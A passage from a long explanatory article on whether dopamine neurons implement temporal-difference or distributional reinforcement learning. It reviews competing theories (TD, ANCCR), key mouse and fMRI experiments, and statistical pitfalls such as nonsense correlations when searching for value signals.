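Other results depend more on which version of TD learning is tested. TD learning predicts that extra sugar will have no effect only if the learner has no situations between trials and so cannot attach value to waiting. It predicts a dip at the second tone only if the learner treats every tone as a fresh start and forgets that sugar is still coming. Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory has produced much of the evidence for TD errors, objects in The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*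 that Jeong's team tested only fairly simple variants, which researchers already knew were inadequate.

The laboratories also disagree about the data. TD learning, unlike ANCCR, predicts that the dopamine response will gradually shift from the reward back to the cue during training. Jeong's team counted this test as evidence for ANCCR, but Uchida's laboratory reported a gradual backward shift in mice the same year.

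The speed of learning poses a separate challenge to the TD account. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each pairing of cue and reward when the rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap. A mouse that gets a tenth as many pairings at ten times the spacing therefore learns just as much in the same period, whereas a TD learner with a fixed learning rate would learn more from the more frequent pairings. Besides ANCCR, at least one other alternative handles timing more naturally. In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) found that both behaviour and dopamine responses to cues follow how much a cue reveals about when the reward will come.

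### Extra rewards with and without a warning

Uchida's laboratory ran the extra-reward test with an added control group. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained 30 mice on two odours. Odour A came on 40% of trials, and water followed it 75% of the time. Odour B came on 20% of trials and was never followed by water. On the remaining 40% of trials, there was no odour or water.

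The mice were then split into three groups. The first continued as before. In the second, the empty trials delivered water 75% of the time without warning. The third group got the same extra water, but a new odour, C, signalled it. Water followed odour A equally often in all three groups.

Mice licked less after odour A when the extra water came unannounced, but not when odour C announced it. The team measured dopamine in eight mice from the second group and five from the third. The dopamine response to odour A fell a lot when the extra water came unannounced and less when odour C announced it.

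A traditional measure of contingency cannot explain the difference, because it gives the same value whether or not odour C signalled the extra water. The measure is the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it. For odour A, this was 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 before the change. Afterward, extra water came 75% of the time on two-thirds of the trials without odour A, so the value fell to 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

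ANCCR has the same difficulty. In both groups, odour A now came before half of all the rewards, so looking back from the reward gives the same result for both, and every later stage of the algorithm depends on that result. Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings, including those from earlier papers, and none produced the observed pattern.

In TD learning, the error when odour A comes on is γV(after the odour appears) − V(just before), because no water has arrived yet. The first term is the same in every group, so whether TD learning can do better depends on the second, which is the value of waiting between trials. The team compared several ways of representing this wait.

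| What the learner represents between trials | Response to odour A with unannounced water | Response to odour A with announced water |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No change | No change |
| Every moment, with perfect timing | Falls | Falls about as much |
| One background situation | Falls | Falls less, but only with implausibly steep discounting |
| A growing belief that the next trial is near | Falls | Falls less, with realistic discounting |
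| *Mice* | *Fell* | *Fell less* |

As a simplified example of the last version, suppose only the next trial counts, and the animal discounts by half for the rest of the wait and by half again for the delay between an odour and its water. Odour A is worth 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 when it appears. Just before it appears, the animal has a 40% chance of getting odour A next, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.075. The response to odour A is the difference, 0.3.

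Unannounced water arrives while the animal is still waiting, so it adds 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.15 to the value of waiting, and the response to odour A falls to 0.15. Announced water is an identical reward, but it comes only after odour C and a further delay, so it adds half as much to the value of waiting, and the response falls to 0.225.

This is a good explanation, and the licking supports it. After odour B, mice in the unannounced-water group stopped licking and gradually started again, as if they sensed the next trial approaching. But the TD family as a whole had not predicted the result before the experiment, because different versions predicted no change, equal falls and unequal falls. The experiment could count against ANCCR because changing its settings couldn't make it fit the result.

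The team had a partial answer to the charge that they chose the state representation to suit the data. They used the TD error to train small recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, to predict value from the odours and rewards alone. The networks received no description of the situations. They still reproduced the pattern, and the larger ones developed activity that resembled the beliefs about the wait in the handmade model. This is better evidence than the handmade model because it removes the most flexible choice the theorist makes.

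Namboodiri's group then adjusted its own theory. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) argue that the mice partly treated odours A and C as the same. If so, a familiar odour still came before every announced reward, which would have protected the response to A. They point out that the mice learned about odour C unusually fast. The mice may well have generalized between the odours, but the original ANCCR did not include such generalization. Having repaired their own theory in this way, these critics of TD learning can hardly object to similar repairs to TD.

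The same paper contains tougher tests for TD learning. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, were each followed by sugar half the time. Then sugar stopped following A. During this phase, one group heard only A, while another also heard B, still followed by sugar half the time. After a phase in which sugar followed neither tone, the original pairings returned. The first group started licking to A again within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had to learn originally, and 40% of those mice never relearned. In ANCCR, each sugar reward without A before it weakens the memory that A comes before sugar, which explains the difference.

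The value-predicting network from Qian's study did not reproduce the difference. An older prediction-error model did, by assuming that the animal infers which of several hidden contexts it is in. A third group of mice tested that assumption. They first learned that A no longer brought a reward, and only in later sessions heard B with sugar. On the hidden-context account, the original memory of A was by then safely stored, so relearning should have been fast, but it was slow. These mice behaved as ANCCR had predicted, though a prediction-error model might still explain all of these results.

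### Testing the whole class

The dispute over versions would matter less if someone could test what they all share. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean worked out how to do this for prediction errors in general. They asked what must be true of a signal that depends only on how good the outcome is and how good the person expected it to be. They made no assumptions about how much the person values a prize or how expectations form.

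Imagine gambles in which you either win or lose $5, with various odds. Caplin and Dean's conditions, or axioms, amount to this:

- If winning produces a larger signal than losing in one gamble, it must do so in every gamble where both can happen.
- If a win produces a larger signal in one gamble than in another, a loss must too, because the difference comes from the expectation.
- If the outcome is certain in advance, the signal must be the same whatever the outcome is.

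A signal that breaks any of these axioms can't be a prediction error of this kind, however the theorist adjusts the values. Robb Rutledge, working with Caplin, Dean and the neuroscientist Paul Glimcher, tested the axioms in 2010 by scanning people's brains as they played gambles with known odds. Activity in the striatum and several other regions satisfied all three. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of the cortex, did not, and looked more like a response to how much an outcome stood out.

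A whole class of theories can therefore fail this test, and for one part of the brain it did. But the test is limited as evidence about TD learning. Brain scans measure blood oxygen, which is at best an indirect sign of dopamine, and the Rescorla–Wagner error would also pass because the axioms don't involve the value of the next situation.

Uchida argues that tests of TD learning should target the term γV(next) − V(current), which makes the error follow changes in value whatever the state representation. In 2020 his laboratory put mice in a virtual corridor and teleported them toward or away from the reward. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens briefly rose after a jump forward and fell after a jump back. If dopamine had carried value itself, it should have moved to a new level and stayed there. This result is also the best reason to doubt that dopamine ramps represent value itself.

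Jeong's team reported that ANCCR reproduces the teleport results. Uchida's group ran the published code and says the simulated signals don't match those results. Uchida adds that ANCCR needs extra assumptions to explain why dopamine dips further when a reward with a 90% chance doesn't arrive than when one with a 10% chance doesn't. TD learning explains this difference without extra assumptions.

### Dopamine responses to other things

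These experiments all concern rewards, but dopamine neurons also respond to many other things. One example is the varied responses in Ben Engelhard's virtual maze, which led Nathaniel Daw to the revised theory that each neuron receives only part of the information used to calculate value.

For example, suppose total value stays at 1 as a mouse moves forward, with γ = 1. The part based on what the mouse sees rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while the part based on its position falls from 0.7 to 0.5. A neuron that receives the visual part shows an error of +0.2, a neuron that receives the position part shows −0.2, and the errors add up to 0. An experimenter recording the first neuron would see a visual response with no apparent connection to reward.

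Ilana Witten, who led the maze study, thinks this fits the anatomy better, since no neuron receives input from the whole brain. It also makes the theory harder to refute with single cells, because it allows a cell almost any response as long as the population adds up correctly. Joshua Dudman objects that the model matches only the general pattern of the recordings, not their actual numbers.

Other dopamine signals don't obviously involve reward. Some dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, respond to threats but not to rewards. In 2025 researchers described action prediction errors in the same region. These measure how far an action departs from what the animal usually does in that situation, so they could build habits without any estimate of value. In 2026 Brown and colleagues described another kind of signal, trajectory errors. According to The Transmitter,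 dopamine in songbirds signals errors in the bird's own song. When a potential mate responded to a male's song, his dopamine neurons stopped responding to his singing and to water, and responded to her call instead.

Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave animals a reward before a cue. The animals still associated the cue with that particular reward. When the team inhibited dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue, these associations disappeared. A single number for "better or worse than expected" doesn't identify which reward the animal received, so the team proposed that dopamine is a general teaching signal.

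Many defenders of prediction errors have moved the same way. Sandeep Robert Datta, a Harvard neurobiologist who co-wrote a defence of the refined theory with Samuel Gershman and others, suggested to The Transmitter that dopamine signals "errors in general". That could be correct, and it would preserve the idea that dopamine helps the brain learn from its mistakes. But nearly every learning algorithm in AI uses some kind of error, so this broader claim gives less support to a match with TD learning in particular.

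Dudman and his colleague Luke Coddington go further and remove the error from their account of dopamine. They note that dopamine neurons in well-trained animals still respond noticeably to fully expected rewards, for which the textbook TD error is 0. In their theory, dopamine sets how fast an animal changes its behaviour, and dopamine declines as the animal improves so that the animal doesn't overcorrect. Paton thinks their theory may be true in some parts of the brain and TD learning in others.

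### Changing the signal

A theorist can fit the temporal-difference (TD) account to a recording of dopamine activity by changing the state representation, but this is harder when the experimenter controls the dopamine signal. Earlier optogenetic work showed that artificial dopamine bursts can cause learning, but not that the bursts have to be TD errors. More recent interventions have produced evidence both for and against the TD account.

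Kutlu raised or lowered the dopamine response to a neutral cue before the cue had predicted anything, and this changed how well the mice learned about it later. The result fits a role for dopamine in novelty or attention better than it fits the classic account. Another result is more damaging to that account. If the dip in dopamine when an expected reward is missing lowers the value of the cue, then removing the dip should slow extinction, the process by which an animal stops responding to a cue that no longer brings a reward. Jeong and colleagues write that extinction got faster when Burwell's team removed the dip. They also report that suppressing dopamine at the moment of reward on tone B trials protected the memory of tone A, as ANCCR had predicted.

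The strongest interventional evidence for TD learning comes from Uchida's laboratory and concerns how the brain might compute the error. In 1997 researchers could only guess at the wiring. Campbell and colleagues tested it without natural rewards. Mice smelled an odour and then, on 75% of trials, received a pulse of light that stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens. Over training, the odour began to trigger dopamine release, the response to the expected pulse shrank, and dopamine dipped when the pulse did not come.

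Meanwhile, striatal neurons that carry the D1 dopamine receptor, called D1 neurons, responded more and more to the odour but not to the dopamine pulse. A value signal should behave this way, since value is a prediction of reward and not a response to it. The other main type of striatal neuron did not change in this way.

The team then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned no task. This let them set the supposed value signal themselves, without having to guess at the animal's state representation. They used seven patterns, including steady trains of pulses and ramps up and down. The D1 neurons followed each pattern, while the dopamine neurons responded to changes in it. Their firing rose when the stimulation began and fell below baseline when it ended. When stimulation started high and ramped down, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then stayed suppressed.

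A simple change detector would respond in much the same way, except during steady stimulation. If value stays at V, then γV − V is negative whenever γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and V = 1, it is −0.1. A pure change detector would return to its baseline, but the dopamine neurons settled below theirs, and further below when the stimulation was stronger. From these responses, the team estimated γ at 0.53 per second, close to the 0.56 that others had found in mice doing an ordinary task, though well below the estimate of 0.9.

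The best-fitting model applied the TD operation once. A model without it fitted badly, and applying it repeatedly didn't improve the fit. The circuit seems to produce a fast positive effect followed by a slower negative one, so that the neurons subtract the recent past from the present. D1 neurons are inhibitory, yet stimulating them first causes a burst of dopamine firing within 50 to 100 milliseconds, presumably because they silence other cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons.

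In one experiment with real water, researchers used a drug to silence the nucleus accumbens in trained mice. Dopamine responses to expected water grew sharply, but responses to unexpected water didn't, and responses to the odour that predicted water shrank. This is what should happen if the drug removes the expectation without affecting the reward.

There is now direct evidence that the brain has a circuit that can perform the central subtraction of TD learning without training on a task. This is stronger evidence of a shared computation than any recording could provide. It does not show that the circuit receives TD values in everyday life, or that the animal learns mainly from the circuit's output.

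The artificial conditions also leave room for doubt. The light drives many D1 neurons at once, which may never happen in ordinary experience. In the odour task, the learned response and the dip were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, and an earlier report had not found these signatures. Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Mesa (2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*) that other brain regions could have contributed because the mice were awake. Namboodiri accepts that the circuit computes a temporal difference but says this doesn't "totally rule out" ANCCR, which he says also compares the current value with the previous one. The behavioural evidence is also thin. The mice moved their faces in anticipation after the odour, but Costa would like to see whether the stimulation changes what they choose.

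## How easily does a search for value signals find them by mistake?

A brain needs values to compute TD errors. The experiments on D1 neurons supplied an artificial value signal, but most of the evidence for natural ones comes from searches. Researchers record many neurons while an animal learns, then look for cells whose firing follows the values in a learning model. By 2018 most of the field accepted that some neurons in the striatum carry action values, the rewards an animal expects from specific actions such as turning left. If these searches often find value signals where there are none, they are poor evidence that brains and AI systems use the same valuation algorithms.

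### From choices to values to neurons

In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions, each rewarded with a certain probability. The probabilities stay fixed for a block of trials and then change without warning. Action 1 might be rewarded 10% of the time in one block and 90% in the next, while action 2 remains at 50%.

Nobody can observe the animal's values, so researchers infer them from its choices. They usually assume a simple form of Q-learning, in which the learner keeps a value, Q, for each action. After each trial, the chosen action's value moves toward the reward by the Rescorla–Wagner rule, with learning rate α, while the other action's value stays where it was. The model then turns the two values into a probability of choosing action 1:

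P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q1 − Q2)))

Here β (beta) sets how strongly the animal favours the better action. If β is 2.5 and Q1 exceeds Q2 by 0.4, the probability is 73%. Researchers find the α and β that make the animal's choices most likely, then run the model with those settings to get a Q1 and a Q2 for every trial.

The last step is a regression that models each neuron's spike count as a weighted sum of Q1 and Q2. If exactly one of the two weights differs significantly from zero, the neuron is classified as an action-value neuron. If both weights do and they have opposite signs, it is classified as a policy neuron, meaning that it follows the probability of a choice. With a 5% threshold for each weight, just under 10% of neurons should qualify as action-value neurons by chance. Studies of the striatum had reported 10 to 40%, depending on the threshold.

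### Neurons that drift

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) tested this method on 20,000 simulated neurons that had nothing to do with the task. Their firing rates took a small random step after every trial, and they were paired with values from simulated learners. The method classified 42% of these unrelated neurons as action-value neurons. It also identified 42% of the simulated neurons that did carry an action value, and missed the rest because of noise.

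The false positives arise because the significance test treats every trial as independent evidence. Action values change slowly because learning is gradual. A neuron's firing rate can change slowly too, as an animal tires or an electrode shifts. Two slowly changing series each have only a few rises and falls, which can easily line up by chance. The simulated sessions averaged 174 trials, and with that many independent trials a correlation of about 0.15 is significant. But if the drift is so slow that a session holds only as much information as ten independent trials, two unrelated series will show a correlation stronger than 0.15 about two-thirds of the time.

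Making sessions longer by doubling the number of blocks did not lower the error rate. With more trials, a smaller correlation counts as significant, but a random walk keeps drifting, so its chance correlations don't shrink to match.

In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule coined the phrase "nonsense correlation" for correlations between unrelated time series, such as death rates and the share of marriages that the Church of England conducted. Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, found that some 70% of about 40,000 recorded neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin or Ethereum.

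A random walk may be a poor model of a neuron's activity, so Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also used real recordings, again paired with values from simulated learners. The method found "action values" in 36% of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and in 23% of 39 neurons from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats. The rate was 43% in recordings from the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum that Makoto Ito and Kenji Doya had published in 2009.

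Some earlier researchers tried to correct for this problem, for instance by removing trends or shuffling spike counts within blocks. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that many unrelated neurons were still classified as value-related even with these corrections. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, tested ten remedies on simulated data and found that most could fail. One was cross-validation, in which researchers fit a relationship on part of a session and check it on the rest. It gave false positives in 92% of simulations when the two series being compared both drifted continuously, because slow drift carries over from one part of a session to the next. Harris argues that two such series should count as correlated only if their relationship holds across repeats of an experiment, which a single session can't show without further assumptions.

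Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's own test follows the same logic. It checks whether a neuron follows the values from its own session more closely than the values from sessions on other days, as a real action-value neuron should. They applied it to Ito and Doya's recordings, where the standard method had classified 32% of neurons as carrying action values, and only 3.6% passed.

The test recognized only 29% of the simulated neurons that carried action values, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's reviewers worried that it would miss real signals. Missed signals probably don't explain the whole drop, since the stricter test lost about a third of the true detections on simulated neurons but removed almost nine-tenths of detections here. The reviewers' stronger objection was that Ito and Doya had themselves reported little action-value coding in these two regions, so finding almost none there is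 weak evidence about the rest of the striatum. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein claim only that nobody had yet shown that the striatum has action values, not that it lacks them.

### Choice probabilities that look like values

An animal can also learn to choose well without computing any action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that used REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly raises the probability of a choice after a reward and lowers it after a failure. Fitting Q-learning to this learner's behaviour still produces the action values Q1 and Q2 for every trial, although the learner never computed either.

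They then simulated neurons whose firing followed this learner's probability of choosing action 1. The standard method classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability rises with Q1 and falls with Q2, so such a neuron should correlate with both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one correlation reaches significance. The neuron is then misclassified because the method counts a nonsignificant correlation as no correlation. Adding the animal's actual choice to the regression only reduced the share to 36%.

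When the question is whether brains and AI systems use the same algorithm, mistaking a policy neuron for a value neuron is more serious than mistaking a drifting neuron for one. A drifting neuron may have no part in the task at all, whereas a policy neuron carries a real and useful signal that belongs to a different algorithm.

### The reply

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalysed their own recordings from 27 rats and three monkeys. The rats had chosen between the two sides of a maze for water. The team used four controls for drift. Two replaced the rat's behaviour, either with behaviour from other sessions, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had done, or with sessions generated by a fitted learning model. The other two used a technique called phase randomization, which replaced the neuron's activity with an artificial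 signal that had the same mixture of slow and fast fluctuations but random timing.

Under three of the four controls, action-value signals exceeded chance in every rat brain area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. The fourth control, comparison with other sessions, gave lower numbers, but they were still above chance in several areas, including the hippocampus and parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues consider that comparison too strict for their data and prefer phase randomization. Blocks always lasted about 40 trials, and the better side switched with each new block, so the values in one session tended to resemble or mirror those in another. The activity of a real action-value neuron would therefore also track values from other sessions fairly well.

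Shin and colleagues' argument about the blocks is sound, but the control they like least, comparison with other sessions, provides better evidence than phase randomization. Harris found that phase randomization can produce many false positives when drift is slow. Shin and colleagues tested it on simulated neurons and found no such problem, but those neurons drifted much faster than Harris's. The correlation between their underlying firing rates on trials ten apart was only about 0.1, and even the conventional test flagged only a little over 10% of the neurons, when 5% was expected. The team had told reviewers that drift in the real recordings occurred over many timescales and that they couldn't build a model to reproduce it. Comparison with other sessions doesn't depend on such a model, so the signals that passed that test are harder to dismiss.

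All four controls share a weakness. To decide whether an area had more action-value neurons than expected by chance, the team used a test that treats neurons as independent, but The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* warns that neurons recorded at the same time are not independent.

Shin and colleagues' reviewers found the first draft convincing but inelegant on drift, and less convincing on policy. They asked for better controls against drift over two rounds of review, and the published summary calls the final analysis rigorous. They still doubted that this method could separate action value from policy. Researchers often use the difference Q1 − Q2 to represent policy and the sum Q1 + Q2 to represent the value of the whole situation. But Q1 is half the sum plus half the difference, so a neuron that follows Q1 also follows a blend of the other two. Most action-value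 neurons in the recordings also followed the sum, the difference or both, which is consistent with this overlap.

One reviewer thought the distinction was ill founded and that the only useful question is how firing relates to the various quantities in a decision. That view is reasonable for learning what a brain region does, but it is less helpful for deciding which algorithm the brain runs, because Q-learning, unlike REINFORCE, needs action values.

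In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, Pan-Vazquez, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) had mice turn a wheel left or right to earn stimulation of their own dopamine neurons. With controls that preserved slow drift, 20.2% of striatal neurons followed action values. The share was 27.3% in the middle part of the caudoputamen, the upper portion of the striatum, but only 13.6% in the nucleus accumbens, which supports the complaint that Ito and Doya's recordings were a poor test case. Models that learn values and models that learn a policy fitted the mice's choices about equally well, and the team couldn't tell the models apart even on simulated choices. The evidence that striatal firing follows something like value is now fairly good, but it is still unclear whether the animal computes action values to make its choices.

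### Prediction errors in brain scans

Drift is less of a problem for claims about prediction errors, because these errors jump up or down with each reward. But they are hard to distinguish from the rewards themselves.

Studies of people often use brain scans (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI). Researchers fit a learning model to a person's choices, compute the prediction error on each trial, and look for places where the signal rises and falls with it. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out what happens if the learning rate in the model is wrong. When rewards come at random from a fixed distribution, the errors computed with two learning rates, a and b, have this correlation:

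correlation = (a + b) × √((2 − a)(2 − b)) / (2(a + b − ab))

Prediction errors calculated with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.5 have a correlation of 0.92. Even with one rate near 0 and the other at 1, the correlation is still about 0.71. The errors remain correlated because their reward part is the same whatever the learning rate, and the expectation never varies more than the reward does.

Scans of 16 people supported this. Wilson and Niv tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1, and the match between prediction errors and activity in the nucleus accumbens hardly changed. The choice of rate mattered more in a second experiment, where the average rewards drifted over time.

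Researchers can get the learning rate badly wrong and still find where in the brain prediction errors appear. But when the learning rate is close to 0, the expectation hardly moves, so the "prediction error" is just the reward minus a constant. The activity of a brain region that responds to reward and predicts nothing will therefore correlate at 0.71 or more with the model's prediction errors, whatever the learning rate. To show that a region carries a prediction error, researchers can test separately whether its signal rises with the reward and whether it falls with the expectation, and require both.

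The insensitivity also has limits. Katahira and Toyama (2021), in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*, simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a rate of 0.4. Both groups' brains responded equally strongly to prediction errors, but the patients' responses looked significantly weaker when the researchers used a rate of 0.3 for everyone in the analysis. Testing reward and expectation separately made the false difference larger, because a wrong learning rate distorts only the expectation.

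### What searching costs

Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, recommend judging a significant result by dividing the test's power, which is the chance of such a result if the effect is real, by the chance of one if it isn't. Multiplying the odds you gave the effect beforehand by this likelihood ratio gives the odds afterward. A single planned test with 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate has a ratio of 0.9/0.05 = 18, so a significant result should move you from even odds to a probability of about 95% that the effect is real. With only 25% power, the ratio is 5.

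Suppose a team could test for any of ten signatures of an algorithm and will report a match if it finds at least one. The tests are independent, and if the brain uses the algorithm, only one of the signatures is really there.

- If the brain doesn't use the algorithm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401.
- If it does, the team finds nothing only when the real signature escapes notice and the other nine tests raise no false alarm. The chance of a reported match is therefore 1 − 0.1 × 0.95⁹ = 0.937.

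The ratio falls from 18 to 0.937/0.401, or about 2.3, so someone who started at even odds should now be only 70% confident. This can happen without cheating. A team that examines two brain areas in each of five time windows has run ten tests, but might not think of them as separate. Adding data until a result becomes significant similarly inflates the false-positive rate. The same arithmetic applies to searching for distributional coding in dopamine neurons, or using probes to search for value signals in a language model.

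Three precautions can raise the ratio again. If the team names one signature before seeing the data, it runs only one test and the ratio is back to 18. If it has already searched, it can take the signature it found and test it once on fresh data. That second test has only a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many places the team looked the first time. The team can also keep all ten tests but set the threshold for each at 0.5%. For a standard test, this cuts the power from 90% to about 67%, and the ratio for the whole search is about 14.

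All of these calculations assume that a test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate, but drift in the recordings can make the actual rate much higher. Researchers can check this by running the whole analysis on recordings unrelated to the task, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did with the motor and auditory cortex. If 40% of unrelated recordings pass, even a single planned test with 90% power has a ratio of only about 2.3 (90% divided by 40%).

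Designing the experiment so that drift can't affect the result is better still. When the experimenter sets the blocks at random, an analyst can generate thousands of alternative block sequences by the same rule and check whether neural activity matches the real sequence more closely than the alternatives. This was the most reliable method in Harris's simulations. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, a large recent survey of the mouse brain, uses it to test for signals about the side on which a stimulus appears. *INTENSE* (2026), which tests methods for calcium imaging, a technique that records neural activity through fluorescence, still found very high false-positive rates without such controls.

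Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed another design that randomly mixes trials with different reward probabilities and marks each kind with its own cue. Once the animal has learned the cues, the analyst compares firing with the reward probabilities, which no longer drift. An action-value neuron's firing should track the sum of the two probabilities, while a policy neuron's should not, provided that both probabilities vary equally. The firing of a neuron that encodes the value of the whole situation would also track the sum, so a stricter version of the test requires firing to track the difference as well. The table shows how many simulated neurons of each kind passed and the implied likelihood ratios for a single neuron.

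| Test | Action-value neurons | Drifting neurons | Policy neurons | Ratio against drift | Ratio against policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 42% | 42% | 38% | 1 | 1.1 |
| Random trials, firing follows the sum | 47% | 4.5% | 6% | 10 | 8 |
| Random trials, firing follows the sum and the difference | 32% | 0.2% | 5% | 160 | 6 |

A ratio of 1 means that passing the standard test doesn't make a neuron any more likely to carry an action value, at least if the alternative is drift like that in the simulation. The new design fixes this, but it works only after learning has finished, so it can't show how values change during learning.

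The strictest test is about 25 times better at ruling out drift than at ruling out policy. Running an analysis on unrelated recordings shows how often it detects a value signal when there is none to find. To learn how often it does so when the brain is running a different algorithm, researchers also have to simulate that algorithm, and they can only simulate alternatives they have thought of.

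## How was a distributional code found in dopamine neurons?

In 2020, Dabney and colleagues took an algorithm that engineers had built for video games and looked for it in recordings of mouse dopamine neurons. They also simulated other explanations for what they found, and one of these gave a false positive in their analysis.

### A crowd of predictors

*Beyond the Average View of Dopamine* (Langdon and Daw, 2020) compares the learning rule to a group of friends who each keep a running estimate of the temperature in July. Some react more strongly to days that are hotter than they expected, others to days that are colder. If every day is the same temperature, they all end up with the same estimate. If the temperature varies, their estimates spread out and together describe how it varies.

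In the algorithm, each friend is a predictor with its own estimate, V, and two step sizes, α⁺ and α⁻. After a reward, the predictor computes its error, δ, and adds α⁺δ to V if δ is positive or α⁻δ if δ is negative. Ordinary TD learning is the special case in which α⁺ and α⁻ are equal.

Suppose a reward is either 0 or 10, with equal probability. A predictor's estimate, V, stops drifting when the average push upward equals the average push downward, so α+ × (10 − V) = α− × V. Solving for V gives 10 × α+/(α+ + α−). Where the predictor settles therefore depends only on the ratio α+/(α+ + α−), which is its asymmetry.

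| α+ | α− | Asymmetry | Settles at | Change after a reward of 10 | Change after a reward of 0 | Error if a reward of 6 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 | +3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 7.5 | +0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

A reward of 6 is higher than two of the predictions and lower than the third. Three ordinary TD learners would all have settled at 5 and shown an error of +1. An "optimistic" predictor leans toward the better of the outcomes that actually occur, so no predictor in this example will settle above 10. If the reward were always 5, all three predictors would settle at 5, so the spread of the predictions carries information that the average leaves out.

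The quantile version used in AI ignores the size of each error. With rewards of 0 or 10, its predictor with an asymmetry of 0.25 would drift to 0, and the one with 0.75 to 10. The rule in the table uses the size of the error, and the numbers it learns are called expectiles. The middle quantile is the median and the middle expectile is the mean, which are 0 and 3 for equally likely rewards of 0, 0 and 9.

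Dabney and colleagues used expectiles to model dopamine neurons because it is physiologically implausible that these neurons signal only the direction of an error. That was sensible, but they chose this version of the algorithm partly to fit what researchers already knew about the neurons.

### One set of recordings, two readings

All the data came from experiments that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory had already published. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, tested whether dopamine neurons subtract the expected reward from the actual one or divide one by the other, and found that they subtract.

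A year later Eshel, Tian and colleagues (2016), in *Dopamine neurons share common response function for reward prediction error*, compared the neurons with one another and reported "striking homogeneity". Nearly every neuron followed the same curve, scaled up or down, and on average one scaling factor per neuron explained 84% of the variation in its responses. Giving each neuron its own threshold, the reward size at which it starts to respond, didn't improve the fit. The researchers had a good explanation of why the brain would be built this way. If all dopamine neurons carry the same message, a target area can read that message from whichever neurons reach it.

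Four years later, Uchida co-authored a paper that used the same neurons as evidence for diversity, and it too gave a good explanation of why the brain would be built that way.

The two papers contradict each other less than they seem to, because they counted spikes over different periods. Dopamine neurons first give a brief burst to any delivery of water, probably because of the feeder's click. Eshel and colleagues counted spikes from delivery to 600 milliseconds afterward. Dabney and colleagues started at 200 milliseconds to exclude the burst. In their reanalysis, the common curve explained 80% of the variance with the original window but only 40% with the later one.

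The later window is defensible, because counting the burst that follows every reward makes it hard to see a neuron drop below its baseline. Extending the window to 1,000 milliseconds did not change the main results. But the later window makes the neurons look more different from each other, and some of the variance it leaves unexplained is presumably noise, because it contains fewer spikes.

The algorithm clearly changed what researchers noticed. According to Dabney and colleagues, one of the earliest studies of how dopamine neurons respond to reward probability mentioned the diversity in their responses only in a footnote. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain*, a review from the Harvard group, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues write that without the algorithm, researchers might have discarded this variability as "noise". That is a fair argument for using algorithms to guide the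 search, but it doesn't settle whether this algorithm is the right explanation of the variability.

### Drops of unpredictable size

In one task, thirsty mice got drops of water in seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres (μl), in random order. The average drop was about 5 μl. On half of the rewarded trials, an odour signalled that water was coming, but not how much. The researchers had made the dopamine neurons sensitive to light, so they could confirm that a cell was a dopamine neuron by flashing a blue light at it. They identified 40 dopamine neurons from five mice this way.

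If reversal points differ between neurons, as the distributional theory predicts, a medium-sized drop should excite some neurons and suppress others.

The reversal point differed between neurons. Some reversed between the two smallest drops and others between the two largest. In response to the 5 μl drop, 13 of the 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 fired significantly below it. The team randomly split each neuron's trials into halves and estimated the reversal point from each half, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.58. Slow drift, a major problem in searches for action values, is an unlikely explanation because the drop sizes came in random order and so didn't change slowly along with it.

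If the step sizes α+ and α− affect a neuron's firing, then firing should rise at one rate for rewards above the reversal point and fall at another rate for rewards below it. The team next measured both slopes for each neuron and computed the same ratio as in the table. The ratio averaged 0.48, close to even, but differed reliably between neurons. Neurons with a higher ratio had higher reversal points, as the rule requires. The team took the slopes from one half of the trials and the reversal point from the other half, so that noise in one measurement would not affect the other.

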